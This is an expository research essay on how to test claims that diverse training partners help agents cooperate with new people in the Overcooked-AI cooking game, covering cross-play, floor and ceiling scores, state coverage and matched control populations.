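# Testing partner-diversity claims in Overcooked: what small kitchens and small human studies can show

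## The claim and the usual test

Overcooked-AI is a two-player cooking game that researchers use to study how well artificial agents cooperate with partners they have never met. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built it as a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked because existing test environments were not designed to make coordination hard. Much of the work with the game is based on the idea that an agent trained with a varied set of simulated teammates should cooperate better with people than an agent trained with only one kind. A diversity claim is the claim that one way of producing this variety yields agents that work better with new people than another way does. The usual evidence for such a claim is a set of scores from a few small maps and, in some papers, a short study with human players.

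### The game and its five kitchens

Two chefs stand on a grid. At every time step, each chef takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact" with the square in front. Interacting can pick up an onion, set it on a counter or drop it into a pot, depending on the square and what the chef is holding. A chef can carry one item at a time. Three onions fill a pot, the soup cooks for 20 steps, and a chef then scoops it onto a dish and carries it to the serving point. Each soup served earns 20 points, and both chefs receive the same reward. Onions and dishes never run out, so time is the only limit on how many soups the chefs can serve.

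Carroll and colleagues report points over 400 steps, at 20 points per soup, so a score of 200 means ten soups. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used tomatoes instead of onions and counted deliveries rather than points, over 540 steps when agents played agents and over 300 when agents played people. Their main agent averaged 10.6 deliveries with a simulated human, which equals 212 points over 540 steps but only about 157 over 400. Comparing raw scores across papers can therefore mislead by several soups.

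A kitchen, which most papers call a layout, is a fixed map of counters, pots, dispensers and serving points. The five original kitchens require different kinds of coordination. The map descriptions below follow Strouse and colleagues, and the stated purpose of each map comes from Carroll and colleagues.

| Kitchen | Map | What it should test |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One tight room that both chefs share | Low-level movement, since the chefs collide very easily |
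| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate rooms with a chef in each; one room has the serving point close by and the ingredients far from the pots, the other has the reverse | Whether each player picks the jobs that suit their side |
| Coordination Ring | A loop that both chefs walk | Agreement on a way round between opposite corners |
| Forced Coordination | Two separate rooms; one has the ingredients and dishes, the other the pots and the serving point | A joint strategy with collisions out of the picture, since neither player can serve a soup alone |
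| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a counter, where a chef can do every job alone by walking | Discovery of a less obvious plan: passing onions across the counter |

In the Coordination Ring, both chefs can walk clockwise or both can walk anticlockwise. Either works equally well, but they block each other if they walk in opposite directions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls such an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem a convention. Researchers expect varied training partners to help because an agent that knows only the clockwise convention is a poor teammate for anyone who walks anticlockwise.

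### Self-play, cross-play and the simulated human

The simplest way to train an agent is self-play, in which it learns by playing with copies of itself. Self-play agents score very well with themselves but tend to fail with a new partner. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, Carroll and colleagues saw that agents which used only the top pot would stand waiting for its soup while the human filled the bottom one. In the Coordination Ring, the agents usually expected movement in one direction and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to self-play agents controlling which situations come up in their own training, so that a new partner takes them into situations they have never seen.

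Cross-play measures how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners without further training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020), which set out this problem, trains several agents separately by the same method and then pairs every agent with every other. The average score of agents $a$ and $b$ together is $J(a,b)$. These scores form a square table, with the self-play scores $J(a,a)$ on the diagonal. The cross-play score is the average of the off-diagonal entries, and the self-play gap is the average self-play score minus the cross-play score. Suppose three agents learn the Coordination Ring, two of them clockwise and one anticlockwise, and matched pairs earn 200 points while mismatched pairs earn 40. Self-play is then 200, cross-play is 93, and the gap is 107, although each agent has learned a good way to play.

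Hu and colleagues recommended cross-play as a "cheap proxy" for a training method's potential with human players. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) defines the goal more narrowly, as learning rules that do well in cross-play with other rational partners who start from the same minimal assumptions, a group that does not obviously include people.

A human proxy, a model that imitates recorded human play, is a closer stand-in for a human partner. Carroll and colleagues gathered about 16 recordings of human pairs playing in each kitchen, split them in half, and trained one imitator on each half. They trained their agents with one imitator and kept the other as the test proxy. When paired with copies of themselves, most imitators matched an average human in three kitchens but fell well short in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

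An agent's best response to a partner is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that scores highest with that partner. Carroll and colleagues trained an approximate best response to the test proxy and used its score as a "gold standard" for other agents. For a group of partners $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, the best response is the policy $a$ with the highest average score, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J(a,\pi_i)$. An agent trained to maximize this average becomes good with people only if the partners resemble people in the ways that affect the score.

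### The two-stage recipe

In nearly every method discussed here, the researcher first builds a partner population, the set of simulated teammates, and then trains a single agent as a best response to it. Fictitious Co-Play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, is the simplest version. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting values, and saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained, for a total of 96 partners. They then trained the learning agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners no longer learned, so only the agent adapted.

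This method is still standard. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the same two steps and varies the partners by randomly altering rewards. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses 16 self-play partners, five standard kitchens and a human proxy. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) trains on a similar mix of play styles and skill levels, and adds human participants.

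The methods differ in their diversity objective, the rule or training term meant to make the population varied. Fictitious Co-Play has no explicit diversity term and instead relies on random starting values to produce different conventions and on saved checkpoints to produce different levels of skill.

Two other methods reward partners for behaving differently from one another. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) introduced Maximum Entropy Population-based training, or MEP, in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. MEP gives each partner a bonus for actions that the population as a whole seldom takes in the same situation. Lupu and colleagues' TrajeDi rewards differences between the partners' whole courses of play. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) gives TrajeDi's training objective as the sum of the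 partners' own scores, the best response's scores with itself and with each partner, and a weighted divergence term, so the partners and the best response train together. Lupu and colleagues first tried TrajeDi in two simple settings and the card game Hanabi.

CoMeDi and COLE are based on scores instead of actions. CoMeDi, from Sarkar and colleagues, adds conventions one at a time, training each to score well with itself and badly with the most compatible convention already in the set. Partners trained this way can learn to sabotage the game once they recognise a stranger, so CoMeDi also starts some training from positions that mixed teams have reached and rewards cooperation from there. COLE, introduced in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), repeatedly finds the strategies that the current population cooperates with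 badly and trains a new strategy to respond to them, rather than using a fixed objective.

In Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP), introduced in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) give each partner a private reward with random weights on game events, so one may favour tomatoes and another may focus mostly on serving. They object that partners in every other population pursue the game's official score, while people may have their own preferences.

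### What a score can show about the claim

A diversity claim has three parts: the objective changes the population, the changed population produces a different agent, and that agent works better with new people. All three must hold, and each can fail separately.

A researcher can check whether the objective changed the population before training the final agent. Zhao and colleagues did this for MEP by measuring population entropy, the entropy (spread) of the partners' average choice of action, at different weights of the bonus. The objective raised entropy, but not at every setting in every kitchen. In Counter Circuit, entropy rose from 0.988 with no bonus to 1.791 at the highest weight. In Forced Coordination, it was 0.970 with no bonus, 1.093 at a weight of 0.02, 0.957 at 0.03 and 1.703 at the highest weight, 0.05.

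The Counter Circuit figure is close to the maximum entropy for six actions, the natural logarithm of 6 (about 1.792), so this population had on average almost no preference among its actions. Some of that entropy must come from randomness within individual partners, because five perfectly predictable partners, five being the default population size, could reach only the logarithm of 5, about 1.61. Population entropy does not separate this randomness from differences between partners. If two partners reach a fork and one always goes left while the other always goes right, the entropy of their average choice is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if both choose at random, even though they then follow the same policy.

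The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the ambiguity by subtracting the partners' individual randomness:

$$JSD = H(\bar{\pi}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\pi_i)$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of the partners' action probabilities. The divergence is 0.69 for the pair with fixed habits and 0 for the random pair. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) applies this measure to its own partner population, CECP, and finds that CECP is about as diverse overall as the Fictitious Co-Play population. The two most similar partners in CECP differ slightly more than the two most similar partners in the other methods' populations. If an agent trained with CECP outscored a Fictitious Co-Play agent, overall variety of action would be a weak explanation for the higher score.

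A real difference between partners may not help the agent. Sarkar and colleagues illustrate two conventions that divide the cooking identically and differ only in the route the chefs walk. A statistical measure counts them as different, yet a player from one team could join the other without lowering the score. A population can also lack a difference that matters. In a kitchen where players could cook either onion or tomato soup, Yu and colleagues found that every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play population had settled on onions, the more efficient choice, despite different random starting values. The final agent also learned to cook only onion soup, and it spoiled the tomato soups of a partner who preferred them.

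Testing whether the population changed the agent requires looking at what the agent does. *PopGen* (2026) counts how often the agent does each job. Its test partners each do only part of the work, and a good teammate should do the rest. With a partner that loads the pot but never serves, the paper's own agent put in 0.23 onions per episode and served 8.14 soups. With a partner that serves but never fetches an onion, the same agent put in 5.18 onions and served none. The self-play agent put in no onions with either partner, so its team cooked nothing when the partner only served. Agents from Fictitious Co-Play and MEP also kept to plating and did little when the partner already had that job. Total scores would have ranked these agents without showing that the difference was in switching roles.

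Testing the last statement, that the agent suits new people better, requires human partners. The early human studies were encouraging. Carroll and colleagues saw the same pattern with people as in simulation, though less strongly, and Strouse and colleagues' participants scored higher with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and preferred it. Simulated test partners give weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how they were produced. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* and *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* both generate new test partners by the procedure that produced the training partners, so success with them shows that the agent copes with more partners of the same kind. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to one of their own results, since their agent did well with untrained partners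 after practising with partners of that kind.

Suppose a new method's agent earns 180 points with human players and the older method's agent earns 160, one soup fewer. If the study is sound, the new agent is the better teammate in those kitchens, but this does not establish that the diversity objective was responsible. MEP differs from Fictitious Co-Play in both its entropy bonus and its second stage, where the agent meets difficult partners more often. Zhao and colleagues removed each ingredient in turn and found that both mattered, but they ran that comparison only with the human proxy, so their scores with real people don't show how much each contributed. More generally, the new agent may do better simply because it met more situations in training. Carroll and colleagues conceded that this might explain their human-trained agent's gains, and Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*,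 later attributed most failures with new partners in Overcooked to agents meeting too few situations in training.

A tie is just as hard to interpret. The objective may not have changed the population, or may have changed it in ways that didn't affect the agent. It may also have produced a better agent, but in a kitchen where almost any competent agent gets the same score.

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. The first step, before training anything new, is to find out how much one agent can outperform another in each kitchen. The next is to match the methods on the skill range of their partners and on the situations their agents meet, and to work out which conventions determine the score in each kitchen, to show what partner variety could contribute. The agents can then be tested with simulated partners that are hard to play with and, if the original kitchens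 prove too easy, in kitchens that demand more coordination. Recruiting people is worthwhile only after these steps. The human study needs a design that separates the agent's effect from the players' own learning and from the order in which they meet the agents, and enough participants to detect a difference of the expected size. Researchers also need to decide before collecting the data whether score, preference or some measure of joint work will settle the claim.

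## Checking how much room a kitchen leaves for a difference

A ceiling effect occurs when almost any competent agent gets close to the best possible score in a kitchen, so agents trained with a better method cannot score much higher. In a floor effect, both agents cooperate so badly that the team earns no more than one player would alone. Before comparing methods, a researcher can check for both problems by measuring the lowest and highest useful scores for each kitchen and each test partner.

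### Measuring the floor and the ceiling

The floor is the score one player earns alone. To measure it, the researcher pairs the agent with a partner that chooses "stay" at every step, then pairs the test partner with a motionless agent, using both starting positions each time. The higher of the two scores is the floor, because either player might be doing all the work. A team can score respectably even if the agent contributes nothing. Carroll and colleagues ran into this problem in training. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to play well and relied on the model to earn the reward.

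A motionless partner can block a corridor, so it is not quite the same as no partner. A partner that acts at random is another option. Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, trained an agent called Albatross that estimates how rationally its partner is playing and adjusts to it. They tested it with partners ranging from random to near-optimal. Two random agents score nothing together, so Albatross's score with a random partner comes mostly from its own actions.

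The floor depends heavily on the map. Li and colleagues point out that each player in Asymmetric Advantages can complete the whole cooking process alone. *ROTATE* (2025) describes an agent that trained there with a teammate whose goal was to lower the agent's score. The teammate could not push the score to zero, and the agent learned to do the job alone. In Forced Coordination the floor is zero, because neither player can serve a soup without help.

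The ceiling is the score that the test partner gets when paired with its best response, which Carroll and colleagues call the "gold standard". With a human proxy, the ceiling was lower than the self-play score because the proxy's mistakes limit what any teammate can achieve.

Training can also fail to reach the true ceiling. Carroll and colleagues got better results in every kitchen except Forced Coordination by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the human model. It is sensible to train several candidates, keep the best, and score it again on fresh games so that a lucky run does not inflate the result. The estimated ceiling was too low if an agent under test later beats it.

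With $S$ for the team's score, $F$ for the floor and $C$ for the ceiling, the normalised score is

$$N = \frac{S - F}{C - F}$$

Suppose one player alone earns 50 points in the Coordination Ring and a best response to the test proxy earns 150 with it. An agent that earns 120 with that proxy has a normalised score of 0.7, and an agent that earns 100 has 0.5. The difference of 20 points, or one soup, is a fifth of the range between the solo score and the best-response ceiling. If the ceiling were 250, the same soup would be a tenth of the range. Best-response proximity, which matters for choosing simulated partners, also compares an agent with this ceiling.

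The measure can be negative because two players who block each other can earn less than one player alone. It is unreliable when the range between the floor and the ceiling is narrow. With a floor of 90 and a ceiling of 110, an agent at 105 scores 0.75, but it would score only 0.6 if the true ceiling were 115. When the range is only one or two soups, it is more honest to report that the kitchen cannot distinguish between the methods.

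### What ordinary self-play already achieves

Gessler and colleagues trained ten ordinary self-play agents in each original kitchen and paired every agent with every other for 500 games. The agents' self-play scores give a first estimate of the best score possible with these partners, since each agent trained with a copy of itself.

The cut-offs that Carroll and colleagues used to clean their human recordings give a rough floor. They removed games that scored below roughly what one person could earn alone: 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, 150 in the Coordination Ring, 160 in Forced Coordination and 180 in Counter Circuit. Those games lasted about 1,200 steps, so the table lists a third of each cut-off to match 400 steps. The exception is Forced Coordination, where the floor is zero because one person cannot score alone.

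| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap in soups | Rough solo score | Normalised cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 0.1 | 73 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 93 | 1.00 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 5.9 | 50 | 0.28 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 5.2 | 60 | −0.01 |

In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play leaves almost no room for improvement with partners of this kind, so a method with an excellent diversity objective would score about the same as a method with none. Averaging cross-play scores over all five kitchens therefore dilutes any difference in the other three.

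The layout of Cramped Room explains much of its result. The kitchen has one pot, and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes good play there as keeping that pot in constant use without blocking the other chef. A score of 259 is about 13 soups in 400 steps, or one every 31 steps. Cooking takes 20 of those steps, which leaves about 11 for emptying and refilling the pot, and better cooperation could save a few of those at most.

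The tie in Asymmetric Advantages is harder to interpret. Ten agents that work equally well together have compatible plans, but they may all have missed a better one. In later experiments with a different network design, Gessler and colleagues' agents used both pots in Asymmetric Advantages and the Coordination Ring. The researchers say earlier agents struggled to do this. In the Coordination Ring, some agents that practised from more varied starting positions reached about 300 points, far above the 214 in the table. With 300 as the ceiling, the normalised cross-play score there falls from 0.28 to 0.18. A self-play score is therefore best treated as a lower estimate of the ceiling.

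The solo scores are also rough because they are for people, who act more slowly than agents. An agent playing alone would probably earn more, so the true floor for agent pairs is probably higher. A higher floor would lower the normalised scores in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, but it would hardly affect the first two rows, where cross-play and self-play scores are nearly equal.

The average for Counter Circuit also doesn't show how much the pairs varied. Some did as well as in self-play, many scored poorly and some failed entirely. The standard deviation across pairings was 57 points, compared with 2 in Cramped Room. Because the average is almost exactly the rough solo score, it could be misread as a sign that each team had one useful member. A training method could raise this average a long way just by preventing the total failures, without improving the successful pairs. Plotting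 every pair's score would show whether that had happened.

### The range changes with the partner

The near-perfect cross-play scores in Cramped Room do not carry over to play with people. Gessler and colleagues also played with the trained agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration, which included self-play agents. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents made no meaningful progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting an onion down and picking it up again, although they could still have done every step needed to make more soup. This was an informal observation without scores, and these were not the ten agents in the table. Even so, it shows that the ceiling depends on the partner as well as the kitchen, so a kitchen with no room for improvement between similar agents may have plenty when the partner is a person.

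Scores from a recent human study support this. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* compared its own agent, IAD, with one from an earlier method, HiPT. Both agents switch between learned skills during play. The study reports mean scores for 24 people who played with both agents in all five kitchens. These means can be compared with the solo scores below if the games lasted 400 steps, as in Carroll and colleagues' protocol, which the study followed.

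| Kitchen | HiPT with people | IAD with people | Gap in soups | Rough solo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 1.9 | 73 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 3.1 | 93 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 0.7 | 50 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 1.2 | 60 |

The two largest gaps are in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, the kitchens where self-play agents had almost no room to improve when paired with one another. These two kitchens account for 100 of the 152 points by which IAD leads across all five. A researcher who dropped them from a human study because of their cross-play scores would have missed most of that lead.

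In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where cross-play left plenty of room for a difference, the gaps between the agents are small when they play with people, and both score near the floor. Teams with HiPT served two soups per game in Counter Circuit, while one person alone might serve three. IAD's higher score there could mean that it cooperates better or that it gets in the way less, and mean scores this close to the solo level cannot distinguish between the two.

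Small gaps between low scores look large as percentages. In Forced Coordination, the rise from 20 to 35 points is a 75 percent improvement, but it equals three extra soups in every four games. The paper reports improvements of 22 to 47 percent, but calculating them from its mean scores gives 30 to 75 percent.

No one can train a gold-standard agent with a real person, because training takes millions of steps of play. The closest substitute is the ceiling measured with a human proxy, which reflects the proxy's faults. The score of two people playing together is a useful second reference, but an agent can exceed it. In some kitchens, Carroll and colleagues' agent, trained with a model of human play, did significantly better with people than people did with each other.

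The choice of simulated partner can change the range just as much. Mahlau and colleagues tested agents from five methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP, with scripted partners that each follow one fixed habit. In Asymmetric Advantages, with a partner that both loaded the pots and delivered the soup, all five agents scored between 290 and 309, a spread of about one soup, and three of them were within 2.4 points of each other. With a partner that only loaded the pots, they scored between 324 and 377, a spread of more than two and a half soups. This is likely because the first partner did most of the work itself, while the second depended on the agent to deliver. In Counter Circuit, the spread was 56 points with a partner that put onions everywhere and 26 with one that put dishes everywhere. Estimates of how far apart the methods are could therefore differ greatly depending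 on which script a researcher tried in each kitchen.

Researchers can't safely take either end of the range from another paper because, as Mahlau and colleagues warn, versions of Overcooked differ greatly in difficulty. As of January 2024, the newest version of the original code let a chef start cooking before all the ingredients were in the pot, which produces a worthless soup. Earlier versions did not allow this mistake, so they were much easier to learn.

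Human proxies vary too. Mahlau and colleagues found that 58 percent of the actions in the human recordings were "do nothing", and suspect that the game ran too fast for people to react. A proxy that imitates these recordings stands still most of the time. Carroll and colleagues made a proxy act at random when it had been stuck for several steps, and PECAN's developers later also removed the "stay" action. A more active partner can change both the floor and the ceiling, so the researcher needs to measure them with the same game version and proxy as the comparison.

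### Score steps

Each soup earns 20 points, so a single game can end on 0, 20 or 40 points but never on 30. Mean scores can fall between these values. The two-point gap between self-play and cross-play in Cramped Room amounts to one extra soup in ten games. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* reports a slightly smaller gap in the Coordination Ring, where Fictitious Co-Play scored 79.38 with a human proxy and HiPT scored 77.50. With enough simulated games, a researcher can show that such a gap is real, but a person playing a handful of games would be unlikely to notice it.

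Scores are coarser in short games because teams earn points only for whole soups. Suppose one team delivers a soup every 100 time steps and another delivers one every 90. After 400 time steps, both have delivered four soups and earned 80 points. After 1,000, the slower team has delivered ten and the faster team eleven. In real play, delivery times vary from game to game, so an average over many short games would pick up some of the difference. But a person who plays only one short game with each agent may well get the same score with both.

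Longer games therefore give finer scores, although they take more of each participant's time. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) uses 1,000-step games and awards one point per dish, so a score of 10 equals 80 points per 400 steps under the original scoring. Converting a short game's score to a longer game's scale does not make it any finer.

To decide which kitchens to use, the researcher can choose, before training, the smallest difference that would matter to a player, such as one soup per game, and compare it with the range between each kitchen's floor and ceiling scores. If that range is only one or two soups, the researcher can still use the kitchen to check that an agent is competent, but should leave its scores out of the average used to choose between the methods.

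## Ruling out skill range and state coverage

When one agent clearly outscores another in a kitchen with room for a difference, a diversity claim attributes the gap to the variety of conventions among the better agent's training partners. But a varied population usually differs from a plain one in two other ways. Its partners may range more widely in skill, and they may increase the agent's state coverage, which is the share of possible game situations it meets in training. Either difference could raise scores with strangers even if every training partner followed the same convention.

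### Partners of different skill

The Fictitious Co-Play population includes weaker players, the untrained and half-trained copies of its 32 self-play partners. To test how much these weaker players contributed, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the 32 finished partners. They also tried populations in which only some partners had a memory and some had much wider neural networks than others. The table gives mean deliveries in 540-step games, averaged over the five kitchens.

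| Test partner | Finished partners only | Finished partners, varied networks | With weaker copies | With weaker copies, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

Removing the weaker copies from training lowered the score with the human proxy from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7, and the score with untrained partners from 8.6 to 1.0. The second drop is less surprising because only the full agent had practised with partners of that kind. Neither agent had trained with the human proxy, so that comparison is the fairer test.

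Varying the network architecture helped only when the population didn't include weaker copies. Even that gain may have come partly from differences in skill, since a narrow network without memory probably plays worse than a wide one with memory.

Both populations require the same amount of training, because saving a half-trained copy of an agent takes no extra training. The full population is larger, with 96 partners to the reduced one's 32, but another of the team's experiments makes size an unlikely explanation for the result. An agent trained with only 12 partners of mixed skill, drawn from four self-play runs, still made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy, many more than the agent trained with 32 experts.

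Adding more runs raised the score to 9.1 deliveries with eight runs, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32, after which it stayed roughly level up to 128. Going from four runs to 32 therefore added 2.2 deliveries, while including the weaker copies with 32 runs added 5.9.

Conventions may still be important, because a small population may already contain most of the ones a kitchen allows. For example, if a self-play agent is equally likely to learn either direction in the Coordination Ring, four runs have a seven in eight chance of including both.

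In a study with 114 human participants, teams with the full agent also delivered significantly more soups than teams with the agent trained only with finished partners, and participants preferred the full agent.

A new method could therefore beat an older one by a wide margin just because its population includes weaker players. To control for this, a researcher can give both populations the same range of skill. Saving copies of the partners at the same points in training may not achieve this, because one method's partners may learn faster. Strouse and colleagues chose as their half-trained copy the one whose reward was closest to half of the finished agent's. A researcher can do the same for every method and then plot the partners' self-play scores to check that the ranges match.

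Weak partners also create unusual situations, so matching skill does not rule out state coverage as an explanation. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people rarely moved. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had met partners like that in training, but ordinary self-play agents had not. The weaker copies it trained with may have helped because they played badly or because they exposed it to situations that experts never produce. Removing those copies cannot show which, because it takes away both.

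### An alternative hypothesis from 2019

The idea that unfamiliar situations cause most failures dates from the benchmark's introduction. Carroll and colleagues raised it as an alternative explanation for the success of their agent trained with an imitator of human play. The imitator behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so it might have helped by showing the agent a wider variety of states rather than by resembling people.

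They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Agents from population-based training, in which several agents learn by playing one another, should cope with more situations than self-play agents, yet they had the same trouble with the human proxy. Planning agents can handle any state by design, because they search for a good move from whatever position they are in, but they also did badly with the proxy.

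Neither check is decisive. Strouse and colleagues point out that agents trained together for a shared reward tend to end up playing the same way, so population-based training may have added little variety. The planners ran in only two kitchens because planning took so much computation, and they failed because they expected their partner to move optimally, while the human proxy was much slower. Their failure shows that handling every state is not enough if the agent badly misjudges its partner, but it doesn't show how much a learning agent would gain from meeting more states.

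Carroll and colleagues accepted that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance. They proposed testing this by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, and later work on cross-environment training took up the idea.

### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues designed the Button Game, in which poor state coverage looks exactly like a clash of conventions. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. Bob sees which of $2N$ light bulbs comes on and guesses the animal. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

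If Alice presses button $a$, the bulb that lights up is number

$$2a + b$$

where $b$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. An even-numbered bulb therefore always means a cat and an odd-numbered one a dog, whichever button Alice chose. The players have nothing to agree on beforehand, because Bob can be right every time by checking whether the number is even.

Suppose Bob trains with an Alice who always presses button 1. He sees only bulbs 2 and 3, and learns that 2 means cat and 3 means dog. A new Alice presses button 2 and lights bulb 4 or 5. Bob has never seen either bulb, so his guess is arbitrary.

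The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play. Each pair did well together, but many of the mixed pairs failed. The researchers then trained another Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb and got a perfect score with all ten self-play Alices.

A diversity objective tested on this game would produce Alices who favour different buttons, and a Bob trained with them would do far better with strangers than a self-play Bob. The Bob trained with random presses does just as well, though he has never met a convention. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily make the mistake of concluding that the diversity-trained Bob had learned to handle many conventions.

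### Restarting self-play from unfamiliar situations

Random partners are less useful in Overcooked, where a partner who acts at random rarely gets a soup started. Gessler and colleagues instead changed the situations from which self-play begins. Their method, state-augmented self-play, works as follows:

1. Start with ten separate agents and pair every agent with every other for a number of games.
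2. Store every tenth state from those games in a shared pool. A 400-step game supplies about 40 states, each recording where the chefs are, what they hold and what is in the pots.
3. Train each agent in self-play, starting each game from a state drawn at random from the pool.
4. Empty the pool, play the mixed games again with the improved agents, and repeat. The researchers did this ten times.

The agents train for the same number of steps as ordinary self-play agents. They play with one another only to fill the pool and never learn from those games. For example, an agent might start a game in the Coordination Ring halfway along the anticlockwise route, but its partner is a copy of itself. It learns what to do in that position without practising with a partner that always walks anticlockwise.

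The method made almost no difference in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, where ordinary self-play agents already worked well together. The table gives scores for the other three kitchens, first for ordinary self-play and then for the state-augmented version.

| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Self-play gap | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 → 200 | 138 → 193 | 61 → 8 | 87% |
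| Counter Circuit | 163 → 184 | 59 → 140 | 104 → 44 | 58% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 → 269 | 96 → 198 | 118 → 71 | 40% |

The remaining gap is less than half a soup per game in Forced Coordination, about two soups in Counter Circuit, and three and a half in the Coordination Ring. No pair failed completely in any of these kitchens.

The last column understates how much the agents improved with strangers. In the Coordination Ring, the cross-play score more than doubled, but the self-play score also rose by 55 points, so the gap between them shrank less. If self-play is held at its original score of 214, the new cross-play score of 198 closes 86 percent of the original gap. The same calculation gives 78 percent in Counter Circuit and 90 percent in Forced Coordination. By this measure, state-augmented agents work with strangers nearly as well as ordinary agents work with their own copies.

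Differences in skill may also explain some of the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play. In the Coordination Ring, some state-augmented agents found a faster way to work and others did not. Suppose one agent scores 300 points with a copy of itself, another scores 200 with its own copy, and the two score 200 together because the slower one limits the pair. Average self-play is then 250 and cross-play is 200, which leaves a gap of 50 points without any conflict between their conventions for dividing the work.

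### Is Overcooked unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers?

Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is "not suitable" as a benchmark for coordination with new partners, because most failures come from poor state coverage. Their evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where state augmentation (self-play from varied starting states) removed almost the whole gap. It is weaker for Counter Circuit and the Coordination Ring, where gaps of several soups remain and conventions could account for part of them. State augmentation left a large gap in most of the new kitchens they built to require communication, so it does not remove every coordination problem.

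The experiment may exaggerate the effect of coverage. The ten agents that filled the pool were the same ten that the researchers later tested together, so each had practised in situations that its future partners created. All ten also started from positions in the same pool, which may have pushed them towards similar habits, even though they never learned from playing one another. A stricter test would train two groups with separate pools and pair agents only across the groups. If cross-play scores stayed high, the agents would have learned something more general than how to handle nine particular partners.

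The size of the gap also depends on the agents. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, where they trained ten ordinary self-play agents in each of the same kitchens, using the same family of learning algorithms but a network with memory.

| Kitchen | Gap in Gessler and colleagues | Gap in Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
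| Cramped Room | 2 | 66 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 246 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 190 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 126 |

In Forced Coordination, the average cross-play score was 138 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. State augmentation may not close 87 percent of the larger gap, so each new study has to run the control with its own agents.

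The conclusion also rests entirely on games between agents. People create situations that trained agents seldom do, such as leaving plates on several counters, and the pool would contain few of these. State coverage could therefore matter even more with people. But people change their approach during a game and may stick to a plan that the agent would never choose. No one has shown that state-augmented agents do as well with people as agents trained with a varied population.

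Overcooked can still be used to test diversity claims. But a higher cross-play score in the original kitchens is evidence that variety of conventions helped only if the new agent also outscores one trained on a similar range of situations without varied partners.

### The control arms a diversity claim needs

Two extra agents cover the explanations discussed here. The first trains with a plain population that matches the new one in everything except the diversity objective. Usually this means running the new method with its diversity term switched off and keeping the following equal:

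- **Compute.** Count the steps used to train the partners as well as the final agent. Each of Strouse and colleagues' self-play runs lasted a billion steps, so Fictitious Co-Play used about 33 billion in all, while the self-play agent it beat used one billion. Researchers should also try the same number of settings for each method, since a method tuned separately for every kitchen has an advantage over one that runs with its defaults.
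- **Population size.** Match both the number of separate training runs and the number of partners saved from them. Three copies from each of ten runs make 30 partners, but at most ten independently learned ways to play.
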